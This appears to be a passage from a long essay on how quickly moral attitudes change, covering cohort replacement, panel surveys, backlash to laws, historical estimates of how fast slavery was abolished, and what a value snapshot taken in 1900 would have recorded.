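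$$\text{total change} \approx b_1(T_2-T_1) + b_2(C_2-C_1)$$

The first term estimates within-person change and the second estimates cohort replacement.

For example, suppose the surveys took place in 2000 and 2020, $b_1$ is 0.5 and $b_2$ is 0.6. The average birth year rose 17 years, from 1955 to 1972, instead of 20 because the population aged. Within-person change then contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 points and cohort replacement 0.6 × 17 = 10.2 points, a total of about 20. If the actual change was far from 20 points, the trend was not linear and the split is unreliable.

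The first term measures change within cohorts, which includes more than people changing their minds. A cohort's average can also move because members with one set of views die earlier, or because immigrants with different views join it. These effects are probably small over ten years but could be substantial over fifty.

### Age, period and cohort

The decomposition leaves out a third influence, aging. Sociologists distinguish age effects, which come from a person's stage of life; period effects, which come from events that affect everyone at the time; and cohort effects, which come from the conditions people grew up in and persist. If older people are less accepting of divorce, they may have learned to disapprove of it when young, or people may become less accepting as they age.

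No amount of survey data can fully separate these effects, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Write $a$, $p$ and $c$ for the effects of one more year of age, one later survey year and one later birth year. Then

$$a \times \text{age} + p \times \text{survey year} + c \times \text{birth year} = (a+p) \times \text{survey year} + (c-a) \times \text{birth year}$$

Firebaugh's $b_1$ is therefore $a + p$ and his $b_2$ is $c - a$, so these two numbers can't determine all three unknowns. In the example, $b_1 = 0.5$ and $b_2 = 0.6$ fit equally well if ageing has no effect ($p = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$) or if each year of ageing lowers acceptance by 0.2 points ($p = 0.7$, $c = 0.4$).

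The two versions describe the past identically but lead to different forecasts. If the events that had been moving everyone's opinion ended, so that $p$ fell to zero, turnover would keep raising acceptance. The rise would be about 0.5 points a year (0.6 × 17 ÷ 20) if ageing has no effect, but only about 0.3 points a year if ageing lowers acceptance.

Researchers have devised many ways around this, but Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, point out that all of them involve a somewhat arbitrary compromise, such as grouping birth years into bands of different widths. They treat age and period effects together as change within cohorts and compare that with the differences between cohorts. This shows how much of a past trend came from turnover, but not whether today's young adults will keep their views as they age.

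### Interviewing the same people three times

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show directly whether individuals change their views. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 items from three General Social Survey panels conducted between 2006 and 2014. Each panel followed a sample of American adults through three interviews over four years. The items included views on abortion, race and gender, as well as habits such as going to church.

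Two interviews are not enough, because a person who gives a different answer the second time may have changed their mind, misread the question or been in an odd mood. The third interview helps to distinguish these. If changes last, people's third answers should be closer to their second than to their first. If changes are temporary, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey put this into one equation,

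$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi y_2 + (1-\varphi)y_1]$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers and $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The weight $\varphi$ is 0.5 if no change lasts, and approaches 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If every change had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the same answer at the third interview as at the second, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, 0.8% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

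This result was typical, and $\varphi$ was higher for this item than for most. About 40% of the items (75 of 183) showed no evidence of lasting change. For most items, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the share was never above 5%. Most views on gender, family and race seemed to have settled by adulthood.

Even if few people change their minds, they can move opinion almost as fast as turnover does, because turnover is also slow. If 1% of adults made a lasting switch every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 0.5 points a year, almost as much as in the turnover example. In practice some people switch each way, so the net movement is smaller.

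The method may also miss some real change. If an event moved everybody's answers by the same amount, $\alpha$ would absorb the shift and $\varphi$ would not reflect it. Careless answers also pull $\varphi$ towards 0.5, and four years is a short time in an adult life. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels to challenge the conclusion that lasting change is rare after people's formative years. But according to Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, the changes Lersch found were small compared with the lasting differences between people.

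Gay rights were the clearest exception among moral issues. All six of Kiley and Vaisey's items on the subject showed lasting change, including the one on same-sex marriage, which agrees with the calculation above that turnover could not account for the rise in support. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the change to the issue's prominence and to party leaders, including President Obama, who came out in favour of same-sex marriage during those years. Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly in this period, but individuals' answers were steady, so the increase came mainly from cohort replacement. Because the two attitudes rose for different reasons, support for same-sex marriage may be easier to reverse.

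Some of the recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage could come from people switching parties. In the panels, party affiliation showed more lasting change than any other political question, at all ages.

Younger adults changed more on some subjects. On whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women, for example, people over 30 showed no signs of lasting change. But age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 108 items with any lasting change, and on eight of those older people changed more. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until later in life.

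### Topics people avoid discussing

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked why change in some attitudes depends more on generational turnover than change in others. They thought people might rarely revise their views on subjects they find hard to discuss, either because those views are central to how they see the world or because they seldom hear what others think.

To test this, they used answers to 56 World Values Survey questions, collected between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They also asked 802 people online in the same countries how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest topics in most countries.

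They then fitted two statistical models to each question in each country. The simpler one predicted a person's answer from their cohort alone, as if nobody changed their mind after growing up. The other also let the average answer within each cohort rise or fall over time. The ratio of the variation that the two models explain is

$$\tau = \frac{R^2_{\text{cohort only}}}{R^2_{\text{cohort and change over time}}}$$

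A $\tau$ near 1 means that change within cohorts adds almost nothing. Harder topics tended to have a higher $\tau$, as the researchers had expected. $\tau$ rose by about 0.16 in Mexico and 0.15 in Sweden for each standard deviation of extra difficulty, an effect the researchers call consistent but not large. Difficulty did not clearly predict how far opinion moved.

For attitudes to homosexuality in the United States, $\tau$ was about 0.67. This need not conflict with the panel results, because $\tau$ is not the share of a trend that comes from turnover. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey constructed an artificial example in which cohorts started from different levels and every cohort became more accepting, and $\tau$ was 0.72. A value of 0.67 is therefore compatible with many people having changed their minds, as the researchers acknowledge.

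The sample does not include India, China or any majority-Muslim country. The online raters also judged how hard the topics are to discuss now, which may differ from how hard they were in the 1980s. Homosexuality may be easier to discuss today because opinion about it has changed.

### Slow change that speeds up

Turnover sets a slow, fairly even pace, so something else must explain why a few attitudes suddenly speed up. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) proposes a threshold, based on surveys in eighty countries between 1981 and 2014. People who grow up in economic and physical security tend to be more open to social change, but a society's basic values normally shift only as these people replace their elders. The researchers estimate a lag of forty to fifty years between Western societies becoming secure after the Second World War and changes such as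 the legalisation of same-sex marriage. That lag is plausible, since turnover at 0.6 percentage points a year would take 50 years to raise acceptance from 20% to 50%.

They argue that norms on gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality no longer change at this pace. At first the wish to fit in slows change, because people who might tolerate a gay neighbour see that others disapprove. Once enough people have become accepting, the same wish starts to favour acceptance, and people also change their views during their lifetimes. Inglehart's (2018) book chapter, also titled *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, supports the link to security by showing that support for gender equality and acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality are more common in rich countries than in poor ones. The difference could have other causes, so it is weaker evidence than a change in one country's norms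 as it grows richer.

American polls only partly fit the threshold account. Acceptance of same-sex relations barely moved until 1990 and then climbed quickly, but only 13% of Americans called such relations "not wrong at all" in 1990, so any tipping point would have come long before acceptance was the majority view. Approval of interracial marriage, which isn't on Inglehart and colleagues' list of norms, jumped in the polls as it passed 50% in the 1990s, but then went back to rising at roughly its earlier pace. Abortion is on the list, and American opinion on it has hardly moved.

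These differences make the account hard to use for forecasting. Someone in 1990 who knew that acceptance of same-sex relations might rise faster once it reached some level would still have had to guess that level. Conformity can also change what people tell an interviewer before it changes what they think, so some of the fastest rises may come from people admitting to a tolerance they already had.

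### Predicting change from arguments

In 2019 the Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and three colleagues proposed that the direction and speed of change in moral opinion depend on the arguments for each position. The Institute for Futures Studies' *74 predictions on moral and political development* presents their model's forecasts on 74 issues. It begins by contrasting gay rights, where opinion in much of the world shifted rapidly, with abortion, where it has barely changed.

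The model assumes that people keep hearing moral arguments in conversation and in the media. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness, but arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mainly persuade conservatives. So a position with better harm and fairness arguments than its opposite should gain support in both groups, and faster the greater its advantage. In an article from Stockholm University, Strimling applies this to same-sex marriage, where supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. He expects opinion to change more slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography, because there are strong arguments for and against each.

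The model matched 44 years of American polling, but predicting future polls is a harder test. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tried this in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, making their forecasts before the General Social Survey released its 2020 data. They surveyed people about which arguments supported each opinion, then used past polls to convert each opinion's advantage in arguments into a yearly rate of change. They correctly predicted the direction of change on two-thirds of the issues, or three-quarters after excluding issues tied to one-off events.

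Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the arguments do seem to carry some information. A tougher comparison would be a forecast that every trend would continue, which might have done about as well. The survey also moved online for that round, which could account for some of the apparent changes in opinion and some of the model's misses.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested the model's central assumption in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues and found some support for the assumption. But the experiment measured how people respond to an argument they have just read, and Kiley and Vaisey's panels suggest that most changes of opinion don't last.

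The causation could also run the other way, with people choosing arguments to suit opinions they already hold. Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found, according to PsyPost, that people often use harm arguments strategically rather than sincerely when debating women's bodily autonomy. The link between a position and its arguments may also change. The political scientist Matt Miles told Nautilus that power lies with whoever connects moral principles to particular policies. Strimling replied in the same article that a position can be stretched only slightly to fit new arguments. If he is wrong, a persuasive campaign could change an opinion's advantage and therefore the forecast.

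*Was There a Culture War?* by Baldassarri and Park found that Democrats and Republicans had both been moving towards more progressive views on moral issues, with Democrats moving earlier, which fits the model. The fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage since 2022 is hard to reconcile with the model, because the arguments for same-sex marriage are no less about fairness than before.

### Backlash

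One possible explanation for such reversals is backlash, in which a change turns people against it. The economist Brian Wheaton studied the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between men and women into the American constitution. Congress passed it in 1972, but it fell three states short of ratification. By the end of the 1980s, 20 states had added similar amendments to their own constitutions.

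*Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) uses difference-in-differences, comparing how opinion changed in states that adopted an amendment with how it changed in states that did not. If, for example, men's support for equality rose by 20 points in states without an amendment and by only 5 in states with one, the estimated effect would be −15 points, even though support rose in both groups. The method assumes that, without the amendments, opinion would have moved in parallel in both groups of states.

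His data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from "men and women are fundamentally equal" to "a woman's place is the home", and he counted the three positions nearest equality as support. Adopting an amendment lowered support by 5.8 percentage points overall and by about 15 among men. Support among women rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?* puts men's support before the amendments at about 56% and quotes Wheaton's estimate that the amendments set back belief in gender equality by "about a decade or so".

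Wheaton checked several other explanations. Men's opinions had not been drifting apart before the amendments passed. The result held when he compared only counties on either side of a state border, where people are likely to be more alike. Men's views also moved against equality significantly more in states where voters passed an amendment than in states where they rejected one, so the campaigns alone can't explain the effect. Still, this is a working paper, and a national survey of roughly two thousand people includes few men from any one state, so the exact size of the backlash seems less certain than its existence.

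Wheaton attributes the backlash to people's wish to live among others who share their values, and especially to pass them on to their children. When a law favours the opposite values, they push back harder at home and in public. The backlash was stronger among men with children, and it reached the next generation in a weaker form. If he is right, backlash can change living people's minds and also slow the change that comes from generational turnover, because it would have made some of the young men who later replaced their fathers less supportive of equality from the start. Wheaton found no backlash against women entering the workforce or winning elections, which suggests that people were reacting to the law rather than to women's changing position.

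Backlash also occurred against conservative laws. Approval of same-sex marriage rose in states that passed laws against it in the 1990s and 2000s, and Wheaton reports the opposite reaction in states that the Supreme Court forced to allow it in 2015. He finds a similar backlash to nearly every major American social law of the past half-century.

The national polls show why that claim needs care. Approval of interracial marriage kept rising after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, and national support for same-sex marriage was still at its peak seven years after the 2015 ruling. A backlash in some states can coexist with a national rise, because Wheaton measures how much lower support is than it would have been without the legal change. But support for same-sex marriage began to decline only after 2022, which is hard to blame on the 2015 ruling. The brief rise in acceptance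 of abortion after the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right looks more like backlash. The effect of the Equal Rights Amendments on men lasted much longer, and showed no sign of fading for as long as the survey asked the question.

A single survey of men's values in one of those states in the late 1970s couldn't have separated the reaction to the amendment from the longer trend towards equality. A developer who took the resulting lower figure as the men's settled view would have underestimated how far their opinion had already moved.

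## Estimating attitudes before opinion polls: the case of slavery

Gallup's first polls date from 1935, so survey answers can't show the pace of any earlier moral change. Legal slavery, the most common example in arguments about frozen values, had mostly ended by then. Researchers have to estimate how fast attitudes toward it changed from other evidence, chiefly petitions, votes in legislatures, the dates of laws, and published text.

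Petitions, legislative votes, books and laws each record the views of a different set of people. People could sign a petition only if they came across one, a few hundred men voted in a legislature, and books came from people who could write and find a publisher. Laws reflect the wishes of whoever held power, which in some countries was a foreign army. Enslaved people, about a sixth of the United States population in 1800, barely appear in any of these records, so most estimates of "American opinion" on slavery in that period cover only free Americans.

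### Petitions to the British Parliament

Britain has an unusually full record because campaigners there gathered signatures on and off for more than forty years. Petitions in 1788 asking Parliament to end the trade in enslaved Africans collected over 100,000 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. It Wisnae Us, a website on Glasgow's links with slavery, puts the 1792 total at over 400,000. Later campaigns gathered an estimated 750,000 signatures in 1814, when a peace treaty was going to let France resume its slave trade, and an estimated 1.3 million in 1833, when petitioners wanted to end slavery itself.

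| Year | Signatures | Population of Great Britain | Share signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 100,000 | 9.6 million | 1% |
| 1792 | 400,000 | 10 million | 4% |
| 1814 | 750,000 | 12.6 million | 6% |
| 1833 | 1.3 million | 16.7 million | 8% |

The populations are approximate, especially the first two, which predate Britain's first census in 1801. They also include children, so the shares understate how common signing was among adults. *The Movement*, a student history project, quotes the historian Seymour Drescher's estimate that about 20% of British men over 15 had signed a petition against slavery. That looks about right for 1833. Great Britain had roughly 4.8 million men over 15, and a fifth of them is just under a million, so about 340,000 of the 1.3 million names would be women's.

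Petition signatures suggest that at least a fifth of British men opposed slavery in 1833, though some signed twice or to please a neighbour. The other four-fifths may have agreed but never met anyone with a petition, disagreed, or not cared. Unlike a poll, a signature count doesn't distinguish between these groups.

Petition counts also depend on how hard the organisers worked. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* describes how Thomas Clarkson toured Britain between 1788 and 1794, partly to encourage petitions, while planters, merchants and shipowners petitioned on the other side. Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* counts more than 300 petitions from England and 187 from Scotland in what appears to be the 1792 campaign. Scotland had about 15% of the population but sent well over a third of these petitions. The campaigner William Dickson had been touring Scotland, which is a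 likelier explanation than Scots being more than twice as opposed to the slave trade as the English.

People noticed at the time that the number of petitions could mislead. In July 1833, *Petitions to Parliament*, an article in the Monthly Repository (digitised in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition), ranked subjects by how many petitions Parliament had received on them. None of the top four was among the twelve subjects with the most signatures per petition. The magazine, which opposed slavery, blamed "petition-manufacturing machinery" and traced the number of anti-slavery petitions to the Anti-Slavery Society and to Protestant congregations outside the Church of England. The averages support its complaint: the 1792 petitions had about 800 names each (400,000 ÷ 500), and the 1833 petitions about 260 (1.3 million ÷ 5,000). Signatures are therefore a better guide to public support than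 petitions, but *Public Petitions 1780-1918 Userguide and Metadata* describes annual totals by subject only from 1833, so the earlier figures rely on historians' own counts.

The gap between petition campaigns is a bigger problem than any of this. After 1792, petitioning against the slave trade nearly stopped for more than a decade. The French Revolution and the slave rebellion in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had made abolition look dangerously radical. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* argues that abolition eventually succeeded through support in Parliament, not mass popular support. Anyone who estimated opinion from petition signatures alone would conclude that British opposition to the trade collapsed just before Parliament abolished it.

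### Votes in the House of Commons

Votes in Parliament are easier to count. These are the main House of Commons votes on ending the slave trade:

| Year | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | 88 | 163 | 35% |
| 1792 (gradual abolition) | 230 | 85 | 73% |
| 1796 | 70 | 74 | 49% |
| 1805 | 70 | 77 | 48% |
| 1807 | 283 | 16 | 95% |

Support for abolition among members who voted rose by 47 points between 1805 and 1807, but British opinion is very unlikely to have moved that fast. Lord Grenville became prime minister in 1806 and put the government behind abolition. That year Parliament also banned the supply of enslaved people to foreign colonies, which campaigners had presented as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in wartime. Many members who had stayed away in 1805 then voted with the winning side in 1807. Turnout rose from 147 of 658 members (22%) to 299 (45%).

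Turnout had already decided the close vote of 1796. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, complained that enough of his supporters to carry the bill were at the opera. The House of Lords also mattered, postponing the gradual abolition that the Commons had approved in 1792, according to the Sentience Institute's history of the British movement.

The 1833 vote on slavery itself gives no comparable percentage. By then, members mostly accepted that slavery would end and argued about the terms. They agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation and to make most of the freed people keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". The electorate had also changed, because the Reform Act of 1832 had given more men the vote and abolished many of the tiny constituencies where West Indian planters had bought seats. Comparing 1807 with 1833 would therefore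 mix a change in members' opinions with a change in who elected them.

### Fifty abolitions

Laws are even easier to date, and they exist for most of the world. The table lists 50 states that ended legal slavery throughout their territory between 1801 and 1981. Each empire appears once, under the year it freed people in the last of its main slaveholding colonies. Protectorates such as Kuwait appear separately because they kept their own rulers.

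| Period | States that ended legal slavery | Number | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801–1825 | Haiti, Chile, Central American federation | 3 | 6% |
| 1826–1850 | Mexico, Uruguay, Bolivia, Greece, Britain, Tunisia, Sweden, France, Denmark | 9 | 24% |
| 1851–1875 | Colombia, Ecuador, Hawaii, Argentina, Peru, Venezuela, Romania, Netherlands, United States, Portugal, Paraguay | 11 | 46% |
| 1876–1900 | Bulgaria, Cambodia, Spain, Brazil, Korea, Egypt, Madagascar, Zanzibar | 8 | 62% |
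| 1901–1925 | China, Siam (Thailand), Afghanistan, Iraq, Turkey | 5 | 72% |
| 1926–1950 | Nepal, Iran, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Kuwait | 5 | 82% |
| 1951–1975 | Qatar, Bhutan, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, North Yemen, Trucial States (United Arab Emirates), South Yemen, Oman | 8 | 98% |
| 1976–1981 | Mauritania | 1 | 100% |

Abolition had begun a little earlier with partial measures, such as Vermont's in 1777 and Pennsylvania's in 1780. Historians disagree about some of the dates, and a few countries would move to a different row under another reading of their laws.

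The middle half of the change took 78 years. The running share of states that had acted passed a quarter in 1851, with the 13th of the 50 states, and three-quarters in 1929, with the 38th, Iran. That is about 0.6 percentage points a year (50 ÷ 78). Half of the states had acted by 1884.

Counting the 35 countries that now exist in the Americas, each dated by the law that ended slavery on its soil, gives a very different answer. Slavery had legally ended in a quarter of them by 1829, when Mexico abolished it, and in three quarters by 1851, so the middle half took only 22 years. Thirteen of the 35, from Canada to Trinidad and Tobago, share one date because they were British colonies under one act. The method also gives Grenada as much weight as the United States, which had about four million enslaved people in 1860.

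*Legal Slavery v1*, a dataset from the Swedish statistics foundation Gapminder, lists the earliest year in which each of 195 present-day states banned slavery or forced labour by law or signed an international treaty against it. By this measure the change came much later. Gapminder's *Legal slavery in 1950* (2023) reports that 138 countries still had no law against owning people in 1950, so only 57 (29%) had acted, compared with 82% in the table. Gapminder's staff compiled the dates in three days and warn of a large risk that they misread some laws. But most of the difference probably comes from former colonies, which had no law of their own until they passed one.

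Choosing a single abolition date for a country can take a lot of judgment. In France, a king declared in 1315 that anyone setting foot on French soil should be free. The revolutionary government abolished slavery in the colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in the sugar colonies in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Gapminder and the table both use 1848.

### Law and practice

Even the French law of 1794 had little effect in some colonies. Britain was occupying Martinique, so nobody applied the decree there, and the colonial assembly of Réunion refused to apply it, according to Portail Esclavage Réunion's *Abolition slavery*. Mauritania banned slavery in 1981 but made it a crime only in 2007. The Conversation's *Slavery is not a crime in almost half the countries* describes a database of the laws of all 193 United Nations members. Many governments had ended slavery by repealing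 the laws that allowed it, without ever making it a crime. In 94 countries, prosecutors can't charge a person with enslaving someone, according to The National Interest's *Insane*, a reprint of an article by the same researchers.

Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser (2026), in *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor*, date when large-scale forced labour ended in each country, rather than when it was outlawed. They use ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, whose roughly 3,500 experts score countries from 0, where forced labour is widespread and the state accepts or organises it, to 4, where it hardly exists. They count a country as having large-scale forced labour if it scores 0 or 1 for either men or women. By that rule, the United States ended it with the Civil War, the Soviet Union in 1954 as it closed its labour camps, and China in 1979. They concede that one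 could reasonably say China has it today, given reports about Uyghurs. They also had to fill in dates for 23 of their 174 countries from other sources.

Human Progress' *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor* quotes the resulting counts of countries with large-scale forced labour, which were almost 100 at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024. Out of 174 countries, the share without it rose from about 43% to 82% and then 95%. Between 1945 and 1975 the share rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year, twice the rate of the legal change in the table. The practical change also came later, reaching 50% around 1950, while the legal curve passed its midpoint in 1884. The two are not strictly comparable, because forced labour is a wider category than slavery and the lists of countries differ.

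Neither curve has reached a permanent end. The World Economic Forum's *Harnessing Data and Intelligence for Collective Advantage* (2026) estimates that nearly 28 million people are in forced labour. A wider estimate of "modern slavery", which includes forced marriage, was 50 million in 2022, and Common Dreams (2022) reports that 52% of all forced labour was in upper-middle-income or high-income countries. Abolition can also be reversed. In January 2026 the Taliban government of Afghanistan issued a criminal court code under which the type of punishment depends partly on whether the offender is free or a slave, according to ReliefWeb's *COI Query*. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security's *The Taliban's New Criminal Regulation Legalizes Slavery, Violence, and Repression of Women* (2026) relays warnings from human rights organisations that the code makes slavery legal, which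 Afghanistan had abolished in 1923. If the warnings are right, the last row of the table should read 98%, because one state has legalised slavery again 103 years after abolishing it.

Public opinion could change before the law or after it. British petitioners asked for an end to the slave trade 19 years before Parliament agreed, whereas white Southerners in the United States gave up slavery only after losing a war. At least ten of the 50 states abolished slavery while a foreign power occupied, ruled or protected them: Cambodia, Egypt, Madagascar, Zanzibar, Iraq, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the Trucial States. Their abolition dates are better evidence of policy in London, Paris and Rome than of what people in those countries believed.

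### Slavery beside the polled issues

The same method works for American approval of interracial marriage, the fastest-moving item in the 1960 basket. Linear interpolation between polls puts approval at 25% in about 1971 and 75% in about 2006, so the middle half of that change took about 35 years, compared with 78 years for the middle half of legal abolition.

The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of people in one country and the other a share of states. A closer match would be when majorities in different countries changed their view on a single question. Most Swedes already leaned toward accepting homosexuality in the early 1980s, while most Indonesians still condemned it in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. That change has been spreading between countries for at least 40 years and is far from complete, so moral changes seem to normally take several decades to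 spread across the world. A snapshot of one country's attitudes could go out of date much faster.

### Whether abolition would have happened anyway

The 78 years would be a useful rate if abolition came from general causes that also drive other moral changes, but much less useful if it came from one campaign that might never have happened. Historians have argued for eighty years about which explanation is right.

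Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's sugar colonies were in decline by the late eighteenth century and that industrial capitalism no longer needed them. On that account, moral opinion followed economic interest, and other countries would tend to abolish slavery as they industrialised.

Drescher disputed the economic explanation in *Econocide* (1977). He used trade figures to show that the slave colonies were still a growing part of Britain's commerce when Parliament ended the slave trade, so abolition was an expensive choice. In later work he gave much of the credit to a kind of popular campaigning that Britain's newspapers, chapels and Parliament made possible and most of continental Europe lacked. Industrial countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union have since used forced labour on a huge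 scale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that factories make it obsolete.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asks why the British abolition campaign began when it did. Many educated Britons had disliked slavery for decades before 1787, but very few had done anything about it. Brown argues that losing the American colonies changed this by making Britons anxious about their nation's virtue and giving opposition to slavery a political use. The war had also divided the slaveholders, because planters in Virginia and South Carolina would have opposed abolition alongside Jamaica's if they had stayed in the empire. The more important point for estimating staleness is that the attitude existed well before the movement. A poll in 1770 might have found a good deal of disapproval of slavery that petitions, votes and laws don't show.

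The philosopher William MacAskill builds on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that abolition was far from inevitable and that slavery might plausibly still be legal and widespread today without a campaign like the British one.

The best evidence against MacAskill is that people outside Britain were also ending slavery. Vermont, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts acted against it before the British campaign started, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its own slave trade. These cases are less independent than they look, since Quakers in Pennsylvania and London wrote to each other constantly and shared pamphlets. Haiti is stronger evidence, because enslaved people there freed themselves by force and not through British petitions. On the other hand, France restored slavery wherever its army could, and Britain later used warships and treaties to push Brazil and other countries to stop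 importing enslaved people.

Drescher's evidence seems to rule out the simple economic explanation. It doesn't establish MacAskill's stronger claim, because opposition to slavery had appeared in several places and a later campaign might have succeeded if the first had failed. Whether or not MacAskill is right, the 50 dates are far from independent. If Britain had abolished slavery in 1883 instead of 1833, many of the later dates would probably have moved too, and the calculation would give a different rate for the same underlying opinion. A rate estimated from one such chain of events is a weak guide to how quickly the next moral change will come.

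### Attitudes in printed text

Text depends less on single events, because researchers can measure it in every decade and on many subjects. The usual tool is the word embedding, which represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Software adjusts the numbers until words used in similar contexts, such as "nurse" and "doctor", have similar lists. If writers mention nurses mostly near words like "she" and "her", the list for "nurse" ends up closer to those of words for women than to those of words for men.

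Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, trained separate embeddings on American text from each decade of the twentieth century. For a list $M$ of words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations, they calculated

$$d = \sum_{w \in M}\left(\lVert w - v_{\text{men}}\rVert - \lVert w - v_{\text{women}}\rVert\right)$$

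where $v_{\text{men}}$ and $v_{\text{women}}$ are the averages of the lists for words such as "he" and "she". The higher $d$ is, the more closely the texts associate those occupations with women.

The researchers checked the measure against employment and attitudes. In recent news text, the strength of an occupation's association with women explained about half of the variation in the share of women who did the job, and over the century this association moved with census figures. This shows that text tracks employment, which may have little to do with what people thought women ought to do. For attitudes, the researchers used surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated how strongly they associated various adjectives with men or women. The agreement was statistically clear but much weaker. The embeddings also showed large shifts that fit the history. For example, the adjectives closest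 to women changed between the 1960s and 1970s, and those closest to Asian Americans went from words like "barbaric" to words like "passive".

*Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings from Google Books* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) goes back another century. It uses 850 billion words of English from 1800 to 1999 to study 14 groups, including Black, white, Irish, rich and poor people. At least half of the 10 words most closely associated with a group changed from one decade to the next, and the same was true of the top 50. But how positive or negative those words were on average generally stayed about the same for 200 years.

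A snapshot of the descriptions would therefore look out of date within a decade, while a snapshot of only the tone would still look current after two centuries. Most Americans came to approve of interracial marriage during the years these books cover, so the tone of writing about groups seems to be different from the opinions that polls measure. Neither text measure can replace a missing poll without some evidence that it moves with poll results.

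Word counts also depend on which texts are counted. Google Books generally holds one copy of each title, so a little-read sermon counts as much as a bestseller of the same length. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds showed in 2015 that scientific works made up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century, which can look like a change in culture. Language models trained on old text, such as those that Qiu and colleagues built for each century since the thirteenth, have similar limits.

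Garg and colleagues could compare text with surveys only from the 1970s onwards. No such check is possible for the nineteenth century, so estimating a rate of attitude change from its books means assuming that writing was related to opinion then in the same way as it is now. That assumption is probably wrong to some degree that nobody can measure, because mass schooling changed who could write during that century.

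## What a 1900 snapshot would have fixed

Books, newspapers, statutes, court rulings and party programmes from 1900 record moral positions, but they can't show what share of the public held them. A developer at the time could have built a value snapshot from these sources, with a verdict on most moral questions but almost no percentages for public support. This reconstruction mainly covers the United States and Britain, and includes Germany and France where they differed.

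A 1900 snapshot would have included opposition to chattel slavery, the legal ownership of people, since Brazil, the last country in the Americas to allow it, had abolished it in 1888. American law allowed slavery in 15 of the 33 states in 1860 but forbade it in all 45 by 1900, so how bad a frozen past looks depends heavily on the date a writer picks. But other kinds of forced labour survived. Southern US states leased convicts, most of them Black, to mines and plantations, and the agents of King Leopold II of Belgium were forcing villagers in the Congo to collect rubber.

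### Verdicts in law and party programmes

In 1900, American women could vote for president in only four states: Wyoming, Colorado, Utah and Idaho. Britain let some women vote in local elections but none in parliamentary ones. The House of Commons had backed a women's suffrage bill by a majority of 71 in 1897, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. A snapshot of Britain would therefore have included votes for women only if it was based on that Commons vote rather than on the law. Neither major American party promised women the vote in its 1900 platform. The small Social Democratic Party did, and its candidate, Eugene Debs, won 0.6% of the vote. Germany's much larger Social Democratic Party, which won 27% of the vote in 1898, had demanded votes for women since 1891.

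The law on married women's property had mostly changed already. Britain gave wives control of their own property in 1882, and nearly every American state had passed some similar law by 1900. Germany's new civil code, which took effect on 1 January 1900, was more restrictive. It let a husband manage most of what his wife owned and keep the income from it, although she kept her own wages. West Germany ended this arrangement in 1958.

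Americans were more evenly divided over empire. The United States had taken the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and was fighting Filipinos who wanted independence. In the 1900 election the Republicans promised to put down the insurrection, and the Democrats promised independence and called imperialism the most important issue of the campaign. The Republicans won by about 52% to 46%, though many people voted on the economy.

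The Democrats opposed colonial rule in the Philippines partly because their platform held that Filipinos could not become American citizens without endangering the country's civilisation. A snapshot that recorded only their opposition would have agreed with later opinion on colonial rule. If it had also recorded their reasoning, it would have included the same racial beliefs that supported segregation.

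The Supreme Court had approved segregated railway carriages in 1896 by seven votes to one. Southern states were also taking the vote away from Black men, with devices such as literacy tests and poll taxes. The Republicans condemned those devices in their 1900 platform but made no promise to end segregation in trains or schools. Black newspapers, churches and lawyers had been fighting segregation and the loss of the vote for years.

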